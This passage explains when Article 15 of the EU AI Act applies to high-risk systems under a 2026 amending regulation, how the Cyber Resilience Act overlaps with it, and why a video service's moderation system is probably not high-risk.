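Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found shortcomings in these provisions and hoped to inform the technical standards that will fill in the details. Delays to those standards are one reason why the EU has postponed the duty. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, sets these dates:

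| High-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

The first date was originally 2 August 2026. A system already on the market when its date arrives must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore keep selling an older face recognition system to private customers for years without meeting Article 15. Machinery now falls under separate rules, and the Commission must write corresponding AI requirements for it that apply by August 2028.

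Some companies will be able to reuse work they have done for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital components. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them.

The video service's moderation system is probably not high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone high-risk uses, and removing videos from a website isn't obviously any of these. The boundaries are still somewhat uncertain, since the Commission's classification guidelines were only a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. If the service grew enough to count as a very large online platform, the EU's Digital Services Act would require it to assess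 its risks, reduce them and submit to audits. The 2026 regulation makes those duties the starting point for assessing AI built into such platforms, so the operator could include attacks on its moderation system in the same assessment.
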